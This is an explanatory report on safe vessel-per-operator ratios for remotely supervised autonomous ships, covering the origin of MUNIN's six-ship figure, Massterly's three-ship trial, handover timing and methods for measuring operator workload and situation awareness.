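# How many autonomous ships can one operator supervise? Workload, attention and safe vessel-per-operator ratios

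## What does it mean for one person to supervise several autonomous ships?

An autonomous ship can steer itself for part or all of a voyage. Its software works out the ship's position and surroundings from sensors and satellite signals, plans a route and steers clear of other vessels. People called operators still watch over it, usually from a remote operation centre, a site on land where they monitor or control ships (older documents call this a "shore control centre"). The vessel-per-operator ratio is the number of ships assigned to one operator at one time, and nobody has yet established how high it can safely be.

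Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, describe a plan in which one operator supervises six ships, spending about ten minutes on each and so checking all of them every hour. The following example of such a watch, at night on the open ocean, is invented. At 02:00 the operator opens ship A, compares its position with the planned route, and checks the surrounding traffic, the weather and the engine readings. Ship A needs no action, and neither do ships B and C, which take until 02:30. At 02:34, four minutes into the check of ship D, a chime sounds. Ship F has met a group of fishing boats spread across its route, and its automation has found no safe way past, so the operator has to decide what to do. The operator leaves D, works out which way the boats are moving, redraws F's route around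 them and monitors F until it is clear.

That takes twelve minutes. The check of ship D ends at 02:52, and only then does the operator check ship E, which was due at 02:40. No harm results, but for twelve minutes nobody was watching five of the six ships.

### Why companies want it

Crew costs are a large part of the reason for having one person supervise several ships. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) draws on visits, observations and interviews with 44 maritime professionals, mostly around Nordic ferries. One company with a remote operation centre said that onboard crew made up 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs on short routes, and that its business model depended largely on cutting that share. Giving every ship its own operator on land would mostly move the wage bill ashore, so the larger saving comes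 from having each operator supervise several ships.

It also depends on the crew leaving the ship. The same company complained that current rules keep people on board, which undermines the main economic reason for the centre. The electric cargo vessel *Marit*, built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, still carried two people in July 2026 while it waited for final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

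Companies also point to a shortage of officers. In June 2026 the shipping association BIMCO (2026) and the International Chamber of Shipping estimated that the world fleet was short of 39,100 certified officers that year and would need another 113,735 by 2030. Cyprus Mail's *Shipping faces deeper crew shortage* (2026) gives a supply of 1,048,980 officers against a demand for 1,088,080, a gap of about 3.6 per cent. The 2021 edition of the BIMCO and Chamber report had forecast a gap more than twice as large for 2026, around 89,000 officers. The shortage is real, but on present figures it is a weaker argument than cost. Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF Ocean makes a different case to Krogness, that jobs on land widen the pool of applicants to include, for instance, people who use a wheelchair.

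### Modes of work

The operator in the example did two kinds of work, watching and intervening. ISO/TS 23860, the international standard vocabulary for autonomous ships, divides the job into four modes. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), written for the European Maritime Safety Agency, reproduces their definitions.

Monitoring means watching without influencing what the ship does, as with ships A, B and C. The operator may turn a camera or adjust the lights to see better. Strategic control means giving instructions to the whole fleet, much like a master's standing orders on a conventional ship. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fuel-saving policy for certain conditions.

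Under tactical control, the operator changes a condition for one ship, for example by raising the minimum distance at which it may pass other vessels or naming a new port of destination, and the automation works out the rest. Under direct control, the operator sets a particular function instead of leaving it to the automation, with or without a joystick. Moving a waypoint counts, so the operator who dragged F's route around the fishing boats was in direct control.

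These modes differ in how much attention they take. A strategic instruction needs thought, but the operator can usually choose when to give it. In open water, one operator can monitor many ships. A tactical change is quick, but the operator then has to check whether the automation has responded sensibly. Direct control of a difficult manoeuvre takes the operator's full attention throughout. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators to have fewer ships in complex waters and probably only one when mooring.

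An operator can change from one mode to another within a single port call. Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a ship approaching a harbour whose shape makes berthing hard. The operator starts with tactical adjustments and, if these are not enough, controls individual functions remotely. Meanwhile, the harbour office, the vessel traffic service, other ships and any crew on board may need to talk to the operator. The operator could not also give five other ships ten minutes each during such an approach.

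Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of operator error that found about 51 per cent more scenarios for faulty decisions in remote control than in remote supervision. The number of possible scenarios is a poor measure of effort, but the finding is consistent with the view that controlling a ship remotely takes far more effort than supervising one.

### Handover, takeover and the time available

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways control can pass to the operator. In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to the operator, as in Ship F's request. In a takeover, the operator detects the problem and takes control unprompted, for example after noticing on camera an unlit boat that the ship's software has missed. Many other writers use "takeover" for both.

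Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of staffing the supervision of a ship. A backup operator follows the incoming information and judges whether to step in, while a passive operator stands by until the system requests help. A passive operator can cover more ships, and the arrangement works for every problem that the automation recognises. Any other problem is likely to go unnoticed because nobody is watching for it.

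Either way, the operator must act within a critical time window, which runs from the start of a problem to the last moment when action can still prevent harm. Veitch and colleagues used windows of 20 and 60 seconds in their simulator scenarios. A ship making 18 knots covers about 190 metres in 20 seconds and 560 metres in 60 seconds.

The time available in real situations is often longer. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 ship captains about times a junior officer had called them to the bridge. These calls are fairly comparable to a handover because the captain has not been following events and must quickly work out what is wrong. For their most stressful calls, the captains recalled needing 3.1 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and having 8.1 minutes before it was too late.

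A captain may not have those five spare minutes in an emergency. Some captains estimated that they would need as long as 10 minutes, which is more than the average window. All of these figures come from memory and a small sample, and they include a walk to the bridge that an operator at a desk does not have to make. But a captain also gets a briefing from a colleague, while a remote operator may have only alarms and messages to go on. Of 37 stressful calls, the captains rated the officer's handover effective in 27 and the bridge's alarms and messages effective in only 18.

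Porathe asks whether the operator will need "six seconds or six minutes" to understand the situation, and answers that it depends on how complex the situation is and how closely the operator has been following it. An officer on the bridge who has watched an encounter develop may be ready within seconds, while someone who has spent the last 15 minutes on another ship will more likely need minutes. Porathe therefore argues that the automation should never just stop and leave the ship to an unprepared person. It needs a fallback manoeuvre it can carry out itself when the operator is busy or the connection fails.

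### What the job does to the person

Mental workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that their current tasks take up. It depends on more than the number of ships. A single ship entering a narrow strait, with a pilot station calling on the radio, can take up nearly all of an operator's capacity, while six ships on an empty ocean may take up very little. Equipment also adds to the load. Man and Persson visited a centre with up to 13 screens at one workstation.

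Underload is a level of demand so low that attention and performance fall. The ferry routes in Man and Persson's study are a good example, because the ships repeatedly cross the same short corridor, taking 10 to 30 minutes each time. An operator who watches the automation do this all day has very little to do but must be ready to act at any point. The navigators and experts they interviewed worried that operators' minds would wander and their skills would fade, and research on vigilance gives some support to these concerns.

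The three levels of situation awareness are perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Suppose a ship's radar shows another vessel ahead and to starboard. The first level is noticing the echo. The second is recognising that the two courses cross and that the operator's ship has to give way under the collision regulations because the other vessel is on its starboard side. The third is seeing that the ships will pass dangerously close in twelve minutes unless one of them turns. An operator can perceive what is happening around all six ships without anticipating what will happen to any of them.

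Lützhöft and Porathe, in a chapter of *Human-Centred Autonomous Shipping* (2024), describe how the officer on watch on a conventional bridge builds one mental picture of the surrounding traffic from the view outside, the radar and the chart, and keeps contingency plans ready for that one ship. An operator with several ships needs several such pictures, and has to avoid carrying an assumption about one ship over to another. To reduce the operator's workload, the system Krogness describes shows only the most critical information in normal running and switches to a full display when a ship has trouble. This helps in quiet periods, but it also means the operator starts with an incomplete picture of the situation when an alert comes.

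A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer know what the automation is doing well enough to step in quickly. Porathe points out that this will be normal for someone supervising several ships, and harmless while the automation performs well. A case Porathe takes from a crewed ship shows what can happen when it does not. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, with 1,373 people aboard, registered 18 alarms for low lubricating oil in its generators. Each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the generators' safety systems shut them down automatically and the ship lost all propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power. In Porathe's reading, the engineers presumably had not realised that those warnings could end in a sudden shutdown, even though they were on board, a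 few decks from the machinery, and had only one ship to think about.

### Why the average says little

An operator supervising several ships can have too little to do for most of a watch and too much for a few minutes of it. Suppose routine checks take up a fifth of the operator's time during an eight-hour watch, except for fifteen minutes when two ships each need the operator's full attention. Demand is then 20 per cent of the operator's time for seven and three-quarter hours and 200 per cent for the fifteen minutes, when an accident is most likely. The average over the watch is about 26 per cent, which could mislead a manager into thinking the operator can take on more ships.

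More ships would give the operator more to do during quiet hours, which may help prevent underload. But they would also make it more likely that two ships need help at the same time, and that risk would grow faster than the routine work. If requests for help arrive independently, going from three ships to six doubles the routine work but multiplies the number of pairs that might need help at the same time by five, from three to fifteen.

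Teams also make it harder to count ships per operator. One company in Man and Persson's study envisages two navigators and an engineer watching four to six ships between them. That is two or three ships per navigator, four to six for the engineer, and 1.3 to 2 per person. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive at the survey company Ocean Infinity, also describes a small onshore team overseeing several vessels. Sharing six ships among a team is different from supervising six alone, although a headline might give "six ships" for either.

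A team that shares a fleet can also move work around when one member is busy. At another centre that Man and Persson visited, a backup operator takes over monitoring the whole fleet whenever a colleague has a critical event on one ship. The professionals they spoke to thought this could be fragile with larger fleets. In the system that Krogness describes, responsibility passes to another crew if several ships have trouble at once. Both arrangements work only if the people who step in have spare capacity at that moment, so an accurate vessel-per-operator ratio has to count them.

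## How many ships does one operator supervise in current plans and trials?

The plan for six ships per operator that Zhang and colleagues describe comes from MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a research project funded mostly by the European Union that ran from 2012 to 2015. MUNIN's researchers assumed this figure for ships in open water, and their tests never established it. Massterly, a Norwegian company that operates autonomous vessels, began a trial with three ships per person in February 2026, and all three still had crews aboard.

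### Where the figure of six came from

MUNIN examined whether a merchant ship could cross an ocean with nobody aboard. Its test case was a dry bulk carrier about 200 metres long, sailing between Europe and South America. Bulk cargo needs little care on the way, and such a ship spends about two weeks at sea between ports. MUNIN's *Final Report Summary* restricts autonomous operation to the deep-sea part of the voyage. A crew would be aboard for the approach to port and in congested waters, so the operator on land would mostly be watching ships in open water.

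The project also wanted to avoid sending large amounts of data by satellite. In *Human Factors in Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, a set of slides on the project, Porathe (2014) put the cost of a full remote bridge at USD 120,000 a month. An autonomous ship would instead send a very short message every four seconds and a long one every 15 to 60 minutes. It would handle ordinary traffic and weather itself and signal for help in situations it could not handle. The operator would give only high-level commands, such as a change to the voyage plan, and a separate team would take over if someone had to steer the ship from land.

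The ratio of one operator to six ships appears in MUNIN's documents by March 2014. *Control centre for unmanned ships* (Rødseth, 2014) lists it under the heading "Assumptions", along with the other staff for a centre with 100 ships. Every 30 ships would share a supervisor, an engineer, a captain, a relief operator and a situation room for direct control. Porathe's slides from April give the same numbers, also as assumptions, and add that they apply to "mature technology".

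Yet in May 2014 Porathe still called the number of ships "one of the points to be determined" in *Remote Monitoring and Control of Unmanned Vessels*, and expected it to depend heavily on the design of the operator's displays. One proposed display would warn the operator when planned tasks on two ships clashed, for instance when a pilot was leaving one ship just as another pilot was boarding the next. Unplanned clashes are harder to handle, and the April slides list stress and information overload among the risks because several ships might need attention at the same time.

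By 2015 the assumption of six ships per operator had become the project's main hypothesis about its shore centre. *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015) describes three test sessions. In the first two, operators dealt with single events on one ship. Only the third, which the researchers added during the project, gave operators alerts on two ships at once, and the researchers call its result "inconclusive" because they had analysed only limited data. They conclude that the tests gave no reason to reject six ships, which is weaker than showing that six is safe. No session compared six ships with four or eight.

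The project's cost estimate then used the same number. *Quantitative assessment* (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015) sets out a staffing plan for a centre with 90 ships. Each shift has 15 operators with six ships each, plus three relief operators, three supervisors, three engineers and three captains, for a total of 27 people on watch, or 3.3 ships per person. Each post needs about 5.7 employees to cover shifts, holidays, training and absence, so filling all 27 around the clock takes 154 people. Another 15 planners and administrators bring the total to 169. This total may be too low, since Swedish vessel traffic centres employed seven people per post at the time.

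The six-ship ratio depends on supporting staff. If a ship needs precise handling from land, MacKinnon and colleagues expect its operator to go into the situation room with the captain. The relief operator, whose desk has room for six ships, can then watch the operator's other five. If two operators in the same group of five were called away at once, the remaining three would have seven or eight ships each, even with the relief operator's help. In a centre that used the six-ship ratio without relief operators, a single emergency would leave the remaining operators with that many.

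By the project's own figures, the business case did not need a ratio as high as six. The staffing plan pays operators as third officers, the lowest-paid deck officers on the reference ship. At 2014 wages, with the plan's allowances for shifts and employer's contributions, operators cost about USD 46,000 per ship per year when each supervises six ships, USD 91,000 when each supervises three and USD 274,000 when each supervises one. Removing the crew saves an average of USD 945,000 per ship per year in wages and associated costs. Going from six ships to three would use up about 5 per cent of that saving, not counting extra desks and relief operators. Removing a crew of two or three from a small coastal vessel saves much less, so its owner has a stronger reason to want a high ratio.

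Kretschmann and colleagues use the same ratio for an intermediate arrangement they call "ship sitting". Each ship keeps a crew with two fewer officers, and nobody is on the bridge at night. One person on land watches six such ships, and an alarm calls the duty officer to the bridge in an emergency. Supervising these ships is easier than supervising ships with nobody aboard, because someone can respond on the spot, yet the number stays at six. This suggests that six is a convenient planning figure more than an estimate of what one person can handle in each job.

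### The hourly routine

Accounts of MUNIN differ on how the operator would divide an hour. Zhang and colleagues describe ten minutes per ship. In another account, the operator actively checks each ship for five minutes and spends the remaining thirty minutes on general monitoring.

MacKinnon and colleagues say that an operator can check the fleet by cycling through six dashboards, one per ship. The dashboards organise 145 items of information into nine panels, covering matters such as the voyage, the engines and security. Each panel has a flag that is green when all is well, yellow when something needs checking and red when the situation is critical. MacKinnon and colleagues set no timetable for these checks, and the 2014 slides by Rødseth and Porathe contain no hourly routine either.

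The ten-minute figure is better supported. *Remote Operation Centres for Autonomous Ships*, an unsigned wiki article, traces it to two papers published in 2021 and 2022 by Porathe, who had led MUNIN's work on the design of the shore centre. According to the article, the operator would spend about ten minutes "virtually onboard" each ship, checking its progress, the traffic, the weather and how its systems were performing, in order to stay in the loop. Porathe also recalls, in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, that operators were to monitor up to six ships actively "during relaxed conditions". However, the ten-minute figure comes from Porathe's later accounts of what the project intended, and nothing in MUNIN's final report on the centre suggests that anyone tested it as a routine.

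Six ten-minute checks take up the operator's whole hour. Shortening each check to five minutes leaves half an hour for problems, but the operator sees less of each ship. Neither schedule leaves time for a long intervention unless a colleague takes over the other ships.

### Massterly's three-ship trial

Massterly is a joint venture between the technology group Kongsberg and the shipping group Wilhelmsen. Its staff monitor the company's autonomous vessels from a remote operation centre in Horten, Norway, according to Wilhelmsen's *Massterly launches pioneering remote operation centre in Horten*. In November 2024 the company began the Chief-to-Shore project, which has raised the number of ships per operator one ship at a time.

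Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that Massterly received approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and expanded to two vessels per operator in October. In February 2026 the company completed internal testing and started a trial with three ships: the container vessel *Yara Birkeland*, and *Marit* and *Therese*, which carry goods for the grocery wholesaler ASKO.

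The "shore-based operation" moved one person ashore, which left more room on the bridge. That person's job was engineering, not steering. The project's name points to the chief engineer, and its stated aim is to keep engineering expertise connected to the vessel from land. Workboat365 does not name the post, but describes Kenneth Vestly, who worked the first shift with three ships, as a technician at the centre.

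Bridge teams stayed aboard all three ships, and Vestly coordinated with them throughout the shift. "It's the dialogue with the crew that makes it work," Vestly told Workboat365. If an alarm is unclear, the technician can ask someone on the ship to look, which would be impossible with nobody aboard. The article gives no figures for workload, response times or missed alarms, so readers can't tell from it how much capacity Vestly had left.

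The ratio in this trial is three ships per technician, with people still on every bridge. MUNIN's ratio was six ships per operator, with nobody aboard, and that operator was responsible for watching the navigation as well as the machinery but could call on an engineer. A company could reasonably give one engineer three ships and still need a separate navigator for each. The trial is therefore evidence about sharing engineering support between ships, but it provides little evidence about how many ships one person can navigate or keep clear of traffic.

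The technician's equipment is still changing too. Vestly had the kind of information a crew has on board, including alarms, camera pictures and layout drawings of each ship, and some new displays. Massterly and Kongsberg Maritime are now working on dashboards for each vessel, a fleet-wide view, and a "traffic light" system that takes little attention to follow. MUNIN's coloured flags had the same purpose. If the new displays work, they may allow a higher ratio than the first shifts did, but Massterly would need to test that separately.

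The trial was still the latest step in June 2026. *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), the abstract for an Advanced Maritime Technology Conference talk that month, gives the same three dates and describes the three-vessel trial as having begun.

Massterly's long-term plan would move far more of the crew's work ashore than the Chief-to-Shore trial, which left the masters' and navigators' work on board. In a presentation on its centre, Massterly counted six masters, four navigators, four electro-technical officers (who maintain a ship's electrical and control systems) and one chief engineer. It intends to transfer all 15 positions to the centre once its ships are fully autonomous. Automation would then replace the look-out and the helmsman, operators would do the work of the officer on watch, and a supervisor would take the master's role.

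### Ratios in commercial service

Some companies, such as Seafar in Belgium, already sell remote operation as a service. Seafar connects the controls of inland and coastal vessels up to 135 metres long to a centre on land, and the vessels then sail with reduced crews. Its *Operating vessels from shore control center* describes one licensed operator managing "multiple" vessels at the same time, but gives no number.

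Even a vessel-per-operator figure would need some explanation, because Seafar also offers remote support on demand, which it says can save a vessel up to 500 working hours a year. A centre that works this way may serve many vessels over a week while each operator handles only one or two at a time. Dividing the number of customers' vessels by the number of operators would then give a much higher figure than the number any operator handles at once. A useful figure would also have to separate the vessels an operator steers from those they only monitor.

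Haagensen also gives no ratio of ships per person for Ocean Infinity's onshore team. In Man and Persson's study, the company that plans a shared watch would have 1.3 to 2 ships per person, compared with 3.3 in MUNIN's plan, counting everyone on watch.

The table separates plans, trials and commercial operations. Only the Massterly row gives a ratio from real ships.

| Status | Operation | Ships, waters and people aboard | Work on land | Ratio |
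|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | MUNIN's main plan, Kretschmann and colleagues | Bulk carriers on the open ocean, nobody aboard | Monitoring and high-level commands, with relief and specialist staff | 6 per operator; 3.3 per person on watch |
| Planned | MUNIN's "ship sitting", Kretschmann and colleagues | Bulk carriers with a reduced crew and an empty bridge at night | Monitoring while the bridge is empty | 6 per operator |
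| Planned | Company in Man and Persson's study | A fleet of four to six ships | Two navigators and an engineer share the watch | 2 to 3 per navigator; 1.3 to 2 per person |
| Trialled in simulation | MUNIN's third test session, MacKinnon and colleagues | Simulated ships with nobody aboard | Responding to alerts on up to two ships at once | 6 per operator, result inconclusive |
| Trialled at sea | Massterly, Workboat365 | *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese* in Norwegian coastal waters, bridge crews aboard | Engineering supervision | 1 in July 2025, 2 in October 2025, 3 in February 2026 |
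| Routine | Seafar | Inland and coastal vessels up to 135 metres, reduced crews | Remote control and support | "Multiple" per operator, no figure |
| Routine | Ocean Infinity, in Haagensen's account | Survey vessels | Oversight by a small team | "Several" per team, no figure |

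## How are an operator's workload and awareness measured?

Before Massterly gives its technicians a fourth ship, it would need to know how hard they work with three and how much they know about each ship at any moment. Researchers can't observe either directly, so they ask operators how the work felt, test what they know, record their eye movements, heart activity or brain activity, and time their responses to problems. These methods often produce different results, so a study that relies on only one can be misleading.

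### Questionnaires about workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a popular questionnaire that people complete after a task. According to NASA's manual for the first version, they rate mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), their own performance, effort and frustration. They mark each rating on a line with 20 equal intervals, which converts to a score between 0 and 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they pick the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight.

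The table shows invented answers from an operator after a busy hour with six ships.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,005 |

Dividing 1,005 by 15 gives a workload score of 67. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which here is 52.5. This "raw" score is lower because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, counts as much as mental demand.

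Researchers also use scales of different lengths. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), an experiment on steering groups of robots, gives average scores of 9.66 and 11.87 on a 21-point scale. Those scores are near the middle of that scale but would be very low on NASA's original one. A workload score is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

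*Weight watchers*, a paper on the weighting method, points out that people cannot directly mark two scales as equally important. Anyone who chooses consistently ranks all six scales, so the weights are always 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the lowest-ranked scale does not count towards the score, however high its rating. The performance scale runs from good to poor, an order that has confused some people, according to NASA's manual. The *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) entry in the HRI Scale Database, a collection of scales for research on people and robots, lists a test of validity in the original document but no measure of reliability, meaning how consistent the scores are.

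For someone supervising ships, the bigger problem is that one score covers both the quiet hours and the few minutes of overload. Researchers can instead ask for a rating during the task, such as a number from 1 to 5 every few minutes. But a short emergency can start and finish between two ratings, and asking more often interrupts the work. To avoid this, researchers can use a method from NASA's manual, replaying a recording afterwards and stopping it after each part of the task for a rating. In helicopter and supervisory-control simulations, ratings from a replay correlated highly with those people had given at the time.

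### Testing what the operator knows

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests an operator's knowledge of the situation directly. Researchers freeze a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions. With six ships, they might ask where the nearest vessel to ship D is, which of two crossing vessels has to give way, and which ship will need help first. These questions cover the three levels of situation awareness in turn. The researchers check the answers against the simulator's record.

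*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, found stronger evidence for SAGAT than for any other type of awareness measure. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5 per cent of cases, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as designed. Questions that people answer while the task continues detected the expected difference in only 64 per cent of cases. All of this evidence comes from reviews by Mica Endsley, who developed SAGAT, although the reviews draw on more than 200 studies by many researchers.

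Some critics argue that the questions change what people remember and treat as important. For example, a question about ship F may well remind the operator to look at ship F when the simulation resumes. The evidence so far suggests that freezes do not harm performance or raise workload, but it does not settle whether they alter awareness. SAGAT is mostly suited to simulators because nobody can freeze a real ship.

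Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues at Japan's National Maritime Research Institute adapted SAGAT for remote ship operators in *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*. Three of the institute's staff each supervised a simulated 16.5-metre ship alone. The ship followed its waypoints automatically until the remote system broke down and the screen showing the view ahead failed. The researchers then paused the simulation and interviewed the participant about nearby ships and how to get back on the route. When the simulation resumed, the participant steered manually until the view returned and the ship was back on its route, then switched back to automatic navigation. After a second breakdown ended the run, the researchers interviewed the participant again.

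This "modified SAGAT" left out much of what makes SAGAT a test, because Kawashima and colleagues stopped the exercise at preset points and asked about participants' thoughts without scoring the answers. They learned that people in an emergency wanted above all the view ahead and the ship's own position, speed and rudder angle, and that the chart screen was too far from the operator's seat. These findings help with workstation design, but they don't measure how much the operators knew, and no participant had to keep track of more than one ship.

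It is much easier to ask people how aware they felt, as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does. People rate the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had available, and their understanding of the situation. The usual formula is:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Suppose an operator rates both understanding and supply at 5 out of 7 on two watches, but rates demand at 2 on a quiet crossing and 6 in a busy strait. The score is 5 − (2 − 5) = 8 for the crossing and 5 − (6 − 5) = 4 for the strait. It halves even though the operator reports understanding both situations equally well.

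SART partly measures workload. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of control-room operators' ratings in which SART's demand and supply scores grouped with mental demand, time pressure and effort from NASA-TLX, while its understanding score did not. In the paper's own experiment, 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. They rated their overall awareness higher with the screens off and a vibrating vest signalling where other vehicles were coming from than with the screens alone. These ratings can't show whether participants knew more with the vest or only felt surer. A ship-simulator experiment at the Dutch research institute MARIN found a gap between how aware operators felt and how they performed.

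### Eyes, heart and brain

An eye tracker records where a person looks without interrupting them. In *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023) fitted tracking glasses to eight experienced navigators and vessel traffic operators. Each watched three unmanned cargo ships cross the Oslofjord in a simulation lasting about 12 minutes. Two people's recordings were unusable. Five of the other six looked at the map for between 60 and 90 per cent of the time, and the sixth looked slightly more at the video from the ships.

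In the most telling event, one of the ships turned onto a collision course with a leisure boat that was visible on the map but not in the ship's camera picture. Høstmark and colleagues had good recordings of this event from only four people, all of whom later looked more towards the video. The recordings do not show whether they found the boat there, or what they concluded if they didn't. Eye tracking measures the first level of awareness at best, since a person can look at a vessel without realising that it is on a collision course.

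Heart measures are harder to interpret. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found six studies that compared them with other measures of awareness, and four found a link. But heart rate also changes with workload, so a faster heartbeat could mean that the operator has noticed a problem or is struggling to handle it. Short tasks also do not give heart rate time to settle.

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical activity. Researchers divide the signal into frequency bands, including theta (4 to 8 hertz) and beta (13 to 30 hertz), and measure the power in each. Theta power generally rises with workload, but the change can be small. In the multitasking experiment reported in *Effects of Mental Workload Manipulation on Electroencephalography Spectrum Oscillation and Microstates*, theta and beta power each rose by only about a fifth of a standard deviation.

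Muscles also produce electrical signals, which can mask the brain's. Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, compared recordings from six volunteers before and during temporary paralysis. Without paralysis, muscle signals increasingly exceeded brain signals above about 25 hertz, and more so further from the top of the head. Between 50 and 100 hertz, they were five to 200 times as strong over much of the scalp. An operator who talks on the radio, clenches their jaw or turns to another screen could therefore appear to have a busier brain than they do.

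### Extra tasks and outcomes

A secondary task measures the operator's spare capacity. While supervising the ships, the operator might press a key whenever a light comes on, and slower presses suggest that the ships are taking up more attention. The method fails if the operator ignores the light, and the task itself adds work.

Researchers can also measure how much extra monitoring slows the main task. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), a robot-arm experiment, expresses this as a percentage change in completion time. If an operator took 40 seconds to redraw a route with one ship and 50 seconds while monitoring a second, the slowdown would be 25 per cent. In the experiment, extra monitoring slowed operators less on average when they controlled the arm by eye movement than by joystick. The raw NASA-TLX workload score was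 also lower with eye movement, at 18.26 against 32.54.

Outcome measures, such as reaction time and closest point of approach (CPA), relate most directly to safety. Reaction time runs from the start of a problem to the operator's first action. It can be compared directly with the critical time window, although a quick action may be the wrong one. CPA is the smallest distance between two ships as they pass. Suppose a ship making 18 knots is heading straight for an anchored vessel. If it turns by 10 degrees when it is four nautical miles away, it will pass at about 0.7 miles, but if it makes the same turn ten minutes later, at one mile, it will pass at about 0.17 miles. An operator might spend those ten minutes checking one other ship.

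But a comfortable CPA does not prove that the operator was aware of the danger, because the other vessel may have turned first. Collisions are so rare that even a poor operator could finish a short study without one. Researchers can also log utilisation, the fraction of time an operator spends on tasks, but time spent on a task is a poor measure of its difficulty.

### Three ships against five

*EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* (Kari, Gausdal and Steinert, 2022) combined NASA-TLX with EEG. The participants were three men who worked in the maritime sector but were not experienced remote operators. Each man first sat and read quietly, then supervised three simulated ships in an easy scenario and five in a hard one. The EEG equipment limited each part to 10 to 15 minutes.

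| | Easy scenario | Hard scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | 3 | 5 |
| Route | Kristiansund to Trondheim, low difficulty | Vatlestraumen, moderate difficulty |
| Other traffic | 5 or more vessels | 15 or more vessels |
| Visibility | Good, daylight | Bad, night |
| Weather | Moderate wind, calm sea | Strong wind, choppy sea |
| Radio calls | No | Yes |
| Accident risks | None | Two |

All three men gave higher workload scores in the hard scenario. Since everything in the table changed together, the scores don't show how much of the rise came from the two extra ships. Three ships at night in heavy traffic might have been just as demanding. The hard scenario also always came second, so tiredness or practice could have affected the scores. Kari and colleagues report significantly more stress from the number of ships and from the weather, based on the men's own ratings. Those ratings may show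 what the men blamed for their stress, but they don't measure the effect of the extra ships.

The workload scores also don't fit the scale that Kari and colleagues describe. They rose from 3.2 to 18.5 for the first man, from 7.5 to 11.86 for the second and from 5.2 to 16.6 for the third, but a weighted average of ratings from 1 to 7 cannot exceed 7. A score of 18.5 would be close to the maximum if the men used a 21-point scale, but low if they used NASA's scale of 0 to 100. The paper's statistical table gives an average rise in overall workload of 2.66 points, while the six scores imply a rise of about 10.4.

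Some of the printed p-values are wrong as well. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Kari and colleagues used a paired t-test, which compares each person's two ratings. With three people the test has two degrees of freedom, and the p-value follows exactly from the t-value:

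p = 1 − |t| / √(t² + 2)

Three of the paper's results seem to have misplaced decimal points. For overall workload, t is −8.00, which gives a p-value of about 0.015, but the paper reports 0.15. For radio calls, t is −3.02, which gives a p-value of about 0.094, but the paper reports 0.94. For weather, t is 0.11 in the table and 11.00 in the text, and only 11.00 fits the p-value of 0.008. Correcting the decimal points does not change the paper's conclusions about these three results. However, the same test on the six workload scores gives a t-value of 3.23 and a p-value of about 0.08, which is not significant.

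The results also don't rule out an effect from radio calls. Stress from radio calls rose by 2.66 points on average, the same as overall workload. Only the workload increase was significant, because the three men differed more in how they rated the calls. With so few people, an effect has to be both large and very consistent to pass the test.

The EEG results don't separate the effects of ship numbers and weather either. Kari and colleagues found that beta and gamma power correlated most strongly with these two factors. But both factors changed when the hard scenario replaced the easy one, so a brain signal that correlates with one will also correlate with the other. The dataset's 42,084 samples come from three people.

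These correlations may reflect muscle activity. They were highest at electrodes on the sides of the head, where muscle signals are a serious problem, and only the hard scenario included radio calls. The processing Kari and colleagues describe removes sharp spikes and slow drift but would leave sustained muscle activity in the data. In a drone study, *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, beta and gamma were also the only bands to rise significantly with workload. Several of the electrodes involved were again on the sides of the head, so that agreement may reflect muscle activity too.

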